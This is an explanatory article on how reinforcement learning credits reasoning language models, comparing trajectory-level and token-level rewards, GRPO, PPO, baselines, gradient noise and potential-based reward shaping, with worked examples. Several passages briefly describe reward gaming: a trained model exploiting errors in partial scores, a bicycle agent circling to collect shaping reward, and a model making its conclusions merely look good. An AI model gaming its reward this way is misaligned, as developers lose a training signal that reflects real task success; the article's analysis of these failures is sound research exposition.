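# Rewarding whole trajectories or single tokens when training language models to reason

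## What does it mean to reward a whole trajectory or a single token?

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they give an answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For a mathematics problem, a program usually compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 if they agree and 0 if they do not. That single score can apply to a very long text. Models write one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word, and Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions problems that take 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more per answer.

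Training has to turn the single digit into a change in the probability of each of those tokens. The simplest way is to treat everything the model wrote in one attempt as a unit, here called a trajectory (papers also say sequence, response or episode), and to move the probabilities of all its tokens in the same direction. The alternative is finer-grained credit assignment, which means working out which tokens, steps or turns caused the outcome and changing their probabilities more. Researchers disagree about how much the finer grain helps. Some of the disagreement is only about terminology, because "trajectory-level" and "token-level" can describe four separate parts of a training method.

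### Text generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a decision-maker that is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and sometimes receives a reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) applies this scheme to text generation. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, and the action is the next token, $y_t$. The new state is the old text with that token added, so nothing outside the model adds randomness. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model itself, which uses adjustable parameters $\theta$ to give each possible next token a probability. The reward is zero at every token except the last, where it equals $R(x,y)$, the score of the finished answer.

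That last assumption is the usual one, but it sometimes doesn't hold in practice. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in the older style of training from human feedback, developers also subtract a small penalty at every token where the model drifts from a fixed reference copy of itself. Every token then has some reward, but the judgement of quality still comes at the end.

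A coarser description, which theorists call a bandit problem, treats the whole answer as one action and the prompt alone as the state, so the episode ends after a single step. *From r to Q* (2024) and *CPGD* (2025) both present the two descriptions. Choosing between them does not settle whether training is "token-level", as the basic update rule shows.

### The policy gradient, the baseline and the advantage

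The aim of training is to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward over prompts and sampled answers. Nobody can differentiate an answer-checking program, but the model's own probabilities are differentiable, and that turns out to be enough. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in which to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely at the point where the model wrote it. The reward in front sets how far to move, and the expectation averages over many answers sampled from the model. The update therefore makes the tokens of each sampled answer more likely in proportion to how well that answer scored.

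The update sums over tokens because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Raising the log-probability of the answer as a single action is therefore the same as raising the log-probabilities of its tokens, all with the same weight. The bandit view and the token view give the same update as long as the model learns only from its own fresh samples and every token gets the full reward.

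The bare formula is noisy because it depends heavily on which few answers were sampled. With rewards of 0 and 1, it raises the probability of right answers and ignores wrong ones. The standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline $b$, roughly the expected score on the prompt, from $R$. This leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1, so they cannot all rise together, and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the model's own samples is zero. Multiplying that average by $b$ still gives zero, provided $b$ does not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from.

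$R-b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better something did than the baseline. The advantage's sign sets the direction of the update and its magnitude sets the size. The textbook definition applies to a single action. Let $V(s)$ be the average final reward when the model continues from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the same average when its next action is $a$. Then $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. For example, suppose the final reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model would solve a problem 30 times in 100 from a certain point in its working, and 60 times in 100 after writing the next token, that token's advantage is 0.3.

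Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, estimates this number at each token with a value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek saw two problems with this. The second network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes extra memory and computing time. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because usually only the last token gets a score. Their alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has no value function.

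### Four answers to one problem

GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, scores each one, and compares them with each other:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ then receives the same advantage $A_i$. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem, but four are enough to illustrate this with an invented problem. A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 5 pencils. How many are left?

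| Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| "Pencils are always useful. 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 5 = 31." | 1 | +1.73 |
| "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 5 = 29." | 0 | −0.58 |
| "3 + 12 = 15, and 15 − 5 = 10." | 0 | −0.58 |
| "3 × 12 = 32, and 32 − 5 = 27." | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong answer 0.25 below. The squared deviations average 0.1875, whose square root is 0.433, and dividing by that gives +1.73 and three times −0.58. (This is the standard deviation with division by $G$, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write it. Division by $G-1$ would give +1.5 and −0.5, with the same pattern.)

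The comparison works as intended between answers, but it doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless or mistaken ones within an answer. The remark that pencils are always useful contributed nothing to the solution, yet the update reinforces it as strongly as the subtraction that produced 31. The second answer multiplies correctly and makes a mistake only at the end, but its multiplication gets the same penalty as the mistake. The multiplication 3 × 12 = 36 therefore gets +1.73 in one answer and −0.58 in another, for reasons unrelated to the multiplication itself.

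Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this holds for any undiscounted trajectory whose only reward comes at the end. The total reward still to come is the same at every position, and GRPO subtracts one baseline per prompt, so the difference is the same for every token. *TACO* (2026) describes the same effect in a model that writes and runs code partway through an answer, where sound reasoning before the tool call is penalized whenever the call later spoils the result.

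The group mean includes the answer's own reward, which strictly breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the answer it corrects. Han and Hu show that the effect is trivial. Comparing each answer with the mean of the *other* three would give advantages of 1 and −1/3, instead of 0.75 and −0.25, before dividing by the standard deviation. The two sets differ only by a constant factor, which adjusting the size of the training step can offset.

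Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much one problem counts relative to another. If two of four answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1, whereas a single right answer in a group of 64 would get about +7.9. When all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero, so under GRPO the model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

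### Outcome rewards, process rewards and shaping

The pencil example uses an outcome reward, which is a single score for the whole trajectory, based here on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward scores an intermediate step of the reasoning. Since a program can rarely check a step written in ordinary language, process rewards often come from a process reward model, a separate network trained to score steps. Shao and colleagues tried GRPO with both kinds. In the process version, they normalise the step scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. The tokens in a good step can therefore have a negative advantage if several bad steps follow.

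Reward shaping means adding terms to the basic reward to guide or speed up learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) has two typical examples: a bonus for using tools, capped so that the model cannot collect reward by calling them pointlessly, and a penalty that grows as an answer runs past a length limit. Both terms apply to the whole trajectory, so shaping does not by itself imply finer credit. Under GRPO, for example, a length penalty counts equally against an answer's useful and useless tokens. The penalty for drifting from a reference model is also an added term, but PPO applies it to each token separately.

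### Four meanings of "level"

A description of a training method as trajectory-level or token-level may refer to any of these:

- **The reward.** Does a score arrive once, at the end, or also along the way?
- **The credit.** Do all tokens in a trajectory share one advantage, or does each step or token have its own?
- **The correction for stale samples.** Developers usually take several training steps on one batch of answers, and after the first step the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. They correct for this with an importance ratio, the probability of the text under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it, and they ignore updates where the ratio has moved too far from 1, which is called clipping. The ratio can be for a token or for a whole trajectory.
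- **The loss averaging.** Training software needs one number to lower, the loss, and has to combine many token losses to get it. It can average within each trajectory first and then across trajectories, or average over all tokens in the batch at once. With one answer of 4 tokens and another of 7, averaging within trajectories gives each token of the short answer a weight of 1/8 and each token of the long one 1/14. Averaging over all tokens gives every token 1/11.

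These choices are largely independent. PPO starts from an outcome reward but still produces token-level credit, because its value function spreads the outcome over the tokens. Standard GRPO assigns reward and credit per trajectory, applies its correction per token, and averages the loss within each trajectory first. The table follows the formulas in Shao and colleagues and in Lambert, and includes two descendants of GRPO. DAPO changes the averaging, among other things, and Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) changes the correction.

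| Method | Reward | Credit | Correction | Loss averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | trajectory, often with a per-token penalty | token | token | varies between implementations |
| GRPO, outcome reward | trajectory | trajectory | token | within each trajectory first |
| GRPO, process reward | step | step | token | within each trajectory first |
| DAPO | trajectory | trajectory | token | over all tokens at once |
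| GSPO | trajectory | trajectory | trajectory | one term per trajectory |

Shen and colleagues call GRPO's pairing of token-level ratios with a trajectory-level advantage a structural mismatch of granularity. Whether the mismatch does harm is an empirical question, but it does confuse readers. Because the ratio differs from token to token, two tokens in the same answer can receive updates of different sizes, and clipping can remove one token's update but not the other's. These differences reflect only how far the model's probabilities have moved since sampling, though they look like token-level credit. *Self-Credit* (2026) points out that, for models that act over several turns, token-level ratios and clipping carry no information about what each action contributed to the outcome.

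The name GRPO can also refer to different ways of averaging. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods for training agents. It uses plain "GRPO" for a version that averages over all tokens at once and lists the original GRPO paper's averaging as a variant. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) uses the same name for the original averaging, so a gain "over GRPO" may be over either of two baselines.

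*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* compares a "token-level loss" with a "sequence-level loss". In its formulas, the two losses differ in both their averaging and their importance ratio, but neither changes how credit is assigned. If one trains better, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the averaging or the importance ratio is responsible.

### Two rival intuitions

The preference for trajectory-level rewards rests on the idea that only the whole trajectory can be judged reliably. Anyone can check that 31 is the right number of pencils. It is much harder to judge a half-finished line of reasoning, because an odd detour may turn out to be the key idea and a tidy step may lead nowhere. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) states that only the quality of the complete trajectory matters for language models. On this view, any score for a part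 is a guess, and a model in training will learn to exploit the errors in the guess. Giving every token the same credit is crude, but it adds no errors of that kind. Its defenders can also hope that undeserved credit and blame cancel out over many answers, since idle remarks appear in wrong answers as well as right ones. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) gives a derivation along these lines, in which GRPO recovers the correct token-level credit on average over large groups, though it never observes that credit directly.

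The opposing view is that uniform credit is wasteful. Averaging over very many samples is expensive, and in an answer of 50,000 tokens, the few that decided the outcome get the same signal as tens of thousands that did not. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) makes this objection and adds that when a correct answer contains redundant passages, GRPO reinforces them along with the reasoning, so users of the finished model wait and pay for text that contributes nothing. On this view, the pencil remark's +1.73 is an error in the training signal, and even a rough estimate of which tokens mattered should work better than treating them all alike.

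## Can one reward per trajectory teach the right tokens?

The remark about pencils should not get +1.73, but training adds up the updates from thousands of answers, so whether such errors cancel matters more than any single error. They cancel on average if the model learns from its own fresh samples, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### Why the errors cancel on average

Take position $t$ in an answer, and write $g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ for the direction that makes the token there more likely. Trajectory-level training adds $R\,g_t$ to the update on this token's account. $R$ depends partly on the token and partly on everything the model goes on to write. Now keep the text up to and including $y_t$, and let the model finish it many times. The direction $g_t$ stays the same each time, while $R$ averages out at $Q(s_t,y_t)$, the expected final reward after that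 token. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,g_t]=\mathbb{E}[Q(s_t,y_t)\,g_t]=\mathbb{E}[(Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t))\,g_t]=\mathbb{E}[A(s_t,y_t)\,g_t].$$

The middle step subtracts a baseline, $V(s_t)$, which is the expected reward just before the token. This changes nothing on average, because $V(s_t)$ does not depend on which token the model picks.

The left-hand side needs only the score of the finished answer, yet it equals the right-hand side, which contains the token's exact advantage, a quantity nobody has measured. Whatever happens after the token is therefore noise around the right value. Han and Hu use this identity to explain why GRPO can substitute the final reward for a token's advantage in PPO's formula.

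### The Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem

In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) object to the convention of rewarding only the last token, because a reader usually grasps the core of an answer well before its final word. They assume instead that each token earns some reward $r_t$, but that developers can observe only the total, $R=\sum_t r_t$. According to their Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem, training on the total gives the same gradient, on average, as training on the hidden token rewards.

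The proof starts from the policy gradient that developers would use if they could see the token rewards. It multiplies $g_t$ by the rewards expected from position $t$ onwards, since a token cannot affect what came before it. He and colleagues then add the rewards for positions 1 to $t-1$. These depend only on text that already existed when the model chose $y_t$, so they act as a baseline and leave the average alone. The earlier and later rewards together make up the total, which gives

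$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \bar R_t\,g_t\Big],$$

where $\bar R_t$ is the average total reward over fresh completions of the text up to and including token $t$. The answer that the model actually wrote is one of those completions, so its own score is an unbiased estimate of $\bar R_t$. GRPO and similar methods use that one completion for every position.

The theorem assumes that the trajectory's score is the sum of the hidden token rewards. This is a mild condition mathematically, because a token's reward may depend on all the text before it, so any score can be written as such a sum, for example by assigning the whole score to the last token. The assumption matters more in practice, because the theorem covers only what the score includes. An answer checker returns 1 for a correct result even if the argument was invalid, which He and colleagues note can happen in mathematics.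 If the hidden rewards would have penalised the invalid step, the score is not their sum, and averaging cannot restore the penalty.

The theorem also averages over completions sampled from the current model. Samples from an older version of the model violate this condition, and Han and Hu show that clipping the importance ratios adds a separate bias. He and colleagues list GRPO among the methods the theorem covers, but strictly it covers only a simplified version that divides by neither the group's standard deviation nor the length of each answer.

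He and colleagues define "token-level modeling" as having an unbiased gradient, and the simplified GRPO meets that definition. The definition doesn't cover how far a single gradient estimate can stray from the average.

### A good step, a bad step and a filler

Suppose a model starts its solution with a good step half the time and then succeeds with probability 0.8. The other half of the time, it starts with a bad step and succeeds with probability 0.2. Overall it succeeds half the time, so the baseline is 0.5. It also writes a filler word, either "So" or "Then", and the choice doesn't affect the result.

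| Token | Advantage in a success | Advantage in a failure | Chance of success | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good first step | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Bad first step | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Filler word | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column gives the averages that the theorem guarantees. For the good step, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. In any single trajectory, though, the good step and the filler each get either +0.5 or −0.5. In one out of five trajectories that contain the good step, training makes that step less likely, and it does so as strongly as it makes the step more likely in each of the other four. The filler should get zero, but only its average over many trajectories approaches zero. Over 100 trajectories with the same filler word, that average is typically within about 0.05 of zero. Over four, the typical error is 0.25, almost as large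 as the good step's true advantage.

### How the noise grows with length

One filler does little harm, but a reasoning model may write thousands. The update from a whole trajectory is $(R-b)\sum_t g_t$. Given the text before it, each $g_t$ averages to zero, so the earlier directions say nothing about the next one and the cross-products between positions average to zero. Only the squares remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_t g_t\Big\|^2=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2.$$

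A random walk follows the same rule. After $T$ steps in random directions, the average squared distance from the start is proportional to $T$, so the typical distance is proportional to $\sqrt T$. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *The Optimal Token Baseline* and add that the final reward, which is also noisy, multiplies every term in the sum. In the example, $(R-b)^2$ is always 0.25, so the average squared size of the update is exactly a quarter of the sum on the right.

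To put numbers on this, suppose that each choice in the example, whether of first step or of filler, has its own parameter, the log-odds of one option against the other. The true gradient is 0.15 for the first step and 0 for each filler. In any one trajectory, every choice contributes either +0.25 or −0.25. The variance is therefore 0.04 for the first step and 0.0625 for each filler. With $n$ fillers, the noise in the whole update falls to the size of the signal only after averaging over

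$$\frac{0.04+0.0625\,n}{0.0225}\approx 2.8\,n$$

trajectories. This comes to 280 trajectories for 100 fillers and about 27,800 for 10,000.

Real training may be less noisy than this, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens in a text, and those tokens add little noise. *ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a token's expected squared gradient, measured at the model's output scores, is $1-\sum_v p_v^2$, where $p_v$ is the probability of each possible token $v$. For an even choice between two tokens, this is 0.5. If the model is 99% sure of one of them, it is about 0.02, so 25 such tokens add only as much noise as one even choice. The noise therefore depends more on how many real choices an answer contains than on its length in tokens. The signal may also grow with length, if longer answers contain more steps that matter.

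The toy calculation is also too optimistic because it uses separate parameters, so the random updates to the fillers never affect the first step. In a neural network, all tokens share parameters, so noise from the fillers also changes the probabilities of the steps that matter. Li and colleagues attribute a common failure to this noise, in which a model improves for hundreds of training steps before the gradient suddenly surges and accuracy collapses. They observed it with group-mean baselines on an 8-billion-parameter model that learned only from fresh samples, so stale samples were not the cause.

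### Are trajectory rewards "all you need"?

A better baseline can reduce the noise. If developers knew that the model succeeds 80% of the time after a good first step, they could subtract 0.8 instead of 0.5 from the reward of every later token. A filler token after that step would then get +0.2 when the model succeeds and −0.8 when it fails. The mean would still be zero, but the variance would drop from 0.25 to 0.16. No baseline can remove the remaining noise, because the outcome is still uncertain when the model writes the filler.

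Removing it means replacing the outcome itself with an average, as He and colleagues propose in Token-Reinforced Policy Optimization (TRePO). TRePO computes a token's advantage as the average score of fresh completions that start after the token, minus the average score of completions that start just before it. With exact averages, the good step would get +0.3 in every trajectory and the filler would get 0.

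Sampling completions takes a lot of computation, so TRePO starts them only at selected positions and interpolates between those positions. It also reuses completions from later positions when it computes the averages for earlier ones. This reuse saves computation but makes neighbouring averages more similar, which shrinks the estimated advantages, most of all near the start of the answer. He and colleagues left testing TRePO to future work.

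They do expect TRePO and PPO to have an edge over GRPO when developers can train them well, which for PPO means starting with a good value function. They expect this because both methods aim at the average over completions, while GRPO relies on a single completion, and because both let the baseline vary with position. So their title is easy to misread. They argue that the *reward* can stay at trajectory level because developers need no separate labels for tokens, but their own analysis favours assigning *credit* at the token level.

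The evidence they offer for this is weak. It comes from an earlier comparison on programming-contest problems, where PPO solved 22.4% of the test set. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, solved 3.2% even in a version that repeatedly generated new pairs. The two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to credit assignment.

Li and colleagues offer better evidence that a single outcome reward can be used more efficiently than GRPO uses it. Their baseline at position $t$ is a weighted average of the group's rewards. Each answer's weight is the sum of its squared token gradients up to $t$, which they approximate from the token probabilities. Suppose a right answer, with reward 1, has accumulated 1 unit and a wrong answer, with reward 0, has accumulated 3. The baseline is then (1 × 1 + 3 × 0)/4 = 0.25, so the right answer's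 multiplier is +0.75 and the noisier wrong answer's is smaller, at −0.25. In their experiments, groups of four answers with this baseline matched the performance of groups of 32, and training used over 65% fewer tokens.

The advantages in this method change along an answer, but they don't give token-level credit, because the baseline at each position is the same for every answer in the group. A filler token in a right answer therefore gets nearly the same advantage as the decisive step beside it. The method helps by reducing noise and doesn't try to identify which tokens made the answer right. Each answer's own reward also enters its baseline, which introduces a bias. Li and colleagues call this bias negligible, on the order of one over the group size, though this is less obvious for a group of four.

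Splitting the reward more finely can make the noise worse if the score is unreliable. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *S2T-RLHF* about training on human preferences, where a model's rough estimate of what people like replaces an answer checker. They divide the score among sentences first, then, within limits, among tokens.

### How much more data does outcome supervision need?

Knowing that a gradient is unbiased is not enough to determine how many trajectories a learner needs. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies this question for a fixed dataset of trajectories, each with $H$ steps. With process supervision the learner sees the reward for every step, and with outcome supervision it sees only their total.

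Jia and colleagues show that a learner with only the totals can reconstruct the step rewards. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose totals best fit the observed totals, uses it to fill in the missing rewards, and then runs any algorithm designed for step rewards. With $n$ trajectories, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most about

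$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ measures how well the data cover what that policy does. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the learner therefore needs on the order of $H^3C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, times the logarithm. Process supervision also needs at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Outcome supervision thus costs more by at most a polynomial factor in $H$, whereas the conventional view had been that the gap could be exponential.

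Errors in the reconstructed rewards might cancel. A reward function could give step 3 too much and step 7 too little by the same amount, and still fit every total. The proof addresses this problem using states that many trajectories share. If many beginnings lead to the same state and many endings follow it, then beginnings and endings vary independently. An error that varied among the beginnings could not cancel against every ending, so it would show up in the totals.

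Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that outcome supervision needs about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, against $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for process supervision, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and coverage is good. No algorithm can do better, even in a simple chain with two possible actions per step. For a task of 100 steps, outcome supervision therefore needs about 100 times as many trajectories. Both methods need about the same number of labels, however, because process supervision labels all $H$ steps of each trajectory and outcome supervision labels each trajectory once. Outcome supervision requires more generated text, but it can still be less expensive overall when checking a final answer costs much less than judging a step.

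### When the coverage condition fails

The state-action concentrability coefficient $C$ is the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of how often the target policy reaches the pair divided by how often the data contain it. Suppose the data come from choosing between two moves at random at each step, the target policy always makes the same move, and either move leads to the same next state. Then $C$ is 2, however long the task. The corresponding ratio for whole trajectories of $H$ steps is $2^H$, which is more than $10^{15}$ for 50 steps. The result of Jia and colleagues is valuable because it needs only $C$ to be small, not the trajectory ratio.

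In text generation, the small number and the large one are essentially the same. The state is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and the last state contains the entire trajectory. Jia and colleagues note in their analysis of DPO that the condition reduces to coverage of whole trajectories when the actions are tokens. The argument against cancelling errors also fails, because it needs states that can be reached from more than one beginning. Process supervision would not necessarily do better, because its worst-case requirement also grows with $C$. Neither guarantee is therefore much use for a long text, unless different wordings of the same reasoning can count as the same state.

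Training with GRPO also differs from this setting because the model generates its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar polynomial bound for that case. The bound depends on the best coverage that any dataset could provide. The paper also constructs a two-step problem in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more samples than step feedback. The difficulty comes from the number of parameters in the reward function, so keeping trajectories short does not prevent it.

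A more familiar obstacle is that a proof or calculation often works only if every step is right. On a test of 20 true-or-false questions, a student whose grader marks each question learns all the answers in one attempt. If the grader gives only the number correct, 21 attempts are enough, because the student can change one answer at a time. If the grader reveals only whether the whole test was perfect, a student who guesses will succeed about once in a million attempts and learn almost nothing from each failure. Ren and Xie prove that learning from this last kind of feedback can require on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even when $C$ is at most 2.

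The gradient in the all-or-nothing test is still unbiased, but it is zero in nearly every sample and very large, relative to its average, in the rare success. The test also shows how Jia and colleagues' two conditions, additive rewards and good coverage, depend on each other. If the state records whether the student has made a mistake yet, the score becomes an ordinary reward for the last step, and the rewards are additive again. But then coverage is poor, because random guessing almost never reaches the last question without a mistake.

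A pretrained language model does better than random guessing. If it gets each of 20 necessary steps right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 12% of attempts, and GRPO can learn from that success rate. The exponential barrier matters mainly for problems that the model almost never solves.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that longer chains also weaken the signal, in addition to increasing the noise. In Emadi's model, each later step preserves only a fraction $\eta$ of the information about whether an earlier step was good or bad. For a factory process with $\eta=0.85$ and 10,000 tested items, final tests can identify faults up to about 47 stages back. Because this limit grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, testing ten times as many items would add about 14 stages. Emadi suggests that PPO's value functions sometimes predict nearly the same reward for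 all early steps because the outcomes contain too little information to tell those steps apart.

Such decay is not inevitable, since in the two-step example the first step changes the chance of success by 0.6 however many fillers follow. If later steps usually repair an early mistake, the signal fades because the mistake has a small true advantage, and failing to learn from it does little harm. The signal also fades when later steps usually ruin a good start, even though the early step was necessary. If 50 necessary steps remain and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, a correct early step raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point. At 99% per step, the increase is about 60 points. Outcome rewards therefore teach the early steps of a long solution much better once the model can reliably finish it.

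## What can be added to a trajectory's reward, and what does it change?

When a model seldom finishes a problem, it learns little about the early steps from outcome rewards. Developers can add a reward for signs of progress, but a poorly chosen one trains the model to do something other than solve the problem. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

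### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of reward shaping that avoids this failure. The developer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising the state is. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set it to 1. The extra reward is then the change in potential. For example, a cyclist gains potential by riding towards the goal and loses the same amount by riding away, so riding in a full circle earns no extra reward.

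Over a whole trajectory, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The starting state $s_0$ is the prompt, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every answer to a problem. The final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ could differ between answers, so the guarantee requires it to be zero. Shaping then lowers every answer's total by $\Phi(s_0)$, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy score highest unless the developer knows more about the task.

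Suppose the potential is a rough estimate of the chance of success, and it starts at 0.25 for the pencil problem. The table shows a right and a wrong answer over three steps.

| Step | Potential, right answer | Extra reward | Potential, wrong answer | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 → 0.60 | +0.35 | 0.25 → 0.10 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.60 → 0.90 | +0.30 | 0.10 → 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 3 (end) | 0.90 → 0 | −0.90 | 0.05 → 0 | −0.05 |
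| Total | | −0.25 | | −0.25 |

With the outcome reward included, the right answer scores 0.75 and the wrong one −0.25, so they are still exactly 1 apart. The −0.90 at the end only takes back what the model had gained along the way; it doesn't punish the model for finishing. Without this term, the total would include a bonus for ending in a state that looks promising, and a model could raise its score by making its conclusions look good.

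*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when only reaching a goal earns reward, a final potential of zero gives every failed attempt the same total, however close it came. The paper keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning, giving up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

### Why the shaping vanishes in GRPO

GRPO compares the total rewards of answers to one problem. If potential-based shaping lowers the rewards of all four pencil answers by 0.25, the group mean also falls by 0.25 and the standard deviation stays the same. The advantages are still +1.73 for one answer and −0.58 for each of the other three. More accurate potentials would not help, because subtracting the group mean cancels them before any token receives an advantage. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts exploration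 bonuses to potential-based form so that the best policy stays the same, but in GRPO that conversion would also make the bonuses cancel.

Shaping has an effect once a token's credit includes only the rewards from its own position onwards. The extra rewards from position $t$ to the end add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the token's credit becomes

$$R-\Phi(s_t).$$

The potential depends only on the text before the token, so it is a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. If it equals the expected reward $V(s_t)$, it is the position-dependent baseline that gave a filler word +0.2 or −0.8 after a good first step. Klassen notes that shaping lowers both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$ under any policy, so the advantage does not change. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn $Q$, shaping produces the same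 updates as starting from estimates that already include the potentials.

Developers can also give each step only its own shaping term and ignore the later ones. If the potential is exactly $V$, that term is $V(s')-V(s)$, the same advantage that TRePO estimates from fresh completions. But if the potential is wrong, no later term cancels the error, and the guarantee no longer applies.

A bonus therefore affects GRPO's trajectory-level credit only if it differs between answers to the same problem. Such a bonus can change what the model learns to do, which may be what the developer wants, but Ng and colleagues' theorem no longer shows that the bonus is safe.

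### A bonus for better reasoning

An outcome reward treats all correct answers alike, including those that wander or repeat themselves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, try to reward the better ones. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 compare pairs of correct solutions, judging how efficient and how sound the reasoning was, both overall and step by step. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter scoring model on 103,000 such comparisons. The reward they use in GRPO is

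$$r=r_v\,(1-\alpha+\alpha\,q),$$

where $r_v$ is the outcome reward of 0 or 1, $q$ is the reasoning score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A wrong answer gets 0 and a right one between 0.8 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies. Their proof uses potential-based shaping. The potential is the score of the partial reasoning if the final answer is right, and zero otherwise. When the shaping terms are summed over the trajectory, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the score of the finished reasoning, which is the bonus. But the guarantee holds only if the final potential is zero, which would remove the bonus. The potential also isn't a function of the current state, because it depends on whether an answer the model hasn't written yet will be right.

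A small example shows that the theorem is false. Suppose two methods always solve a problem, and their reasoning scores are 0.9 and 0.5. Under the outcome reward they are equally good, but with the bonus they earn 0.98 and 0.90, so only the first is optimal. A weaker claim does hold: a model that can always find a right answer still does best by giving one. Real models can't always find one, and for them the bonus can favour lower accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time with a reasoning score of 0.5 earns 0.81 on average, while one that is right 85% of the time with a score of 1 earns 0.85.

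GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens the bonus when every answer in a group is right. With reasoning scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training pushes against the last answer, which is correct, more than twice as hard as against each wrong answer in the pencil group. Reducing $\alpha$ would not help, because in such a group it only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO removes both effects.

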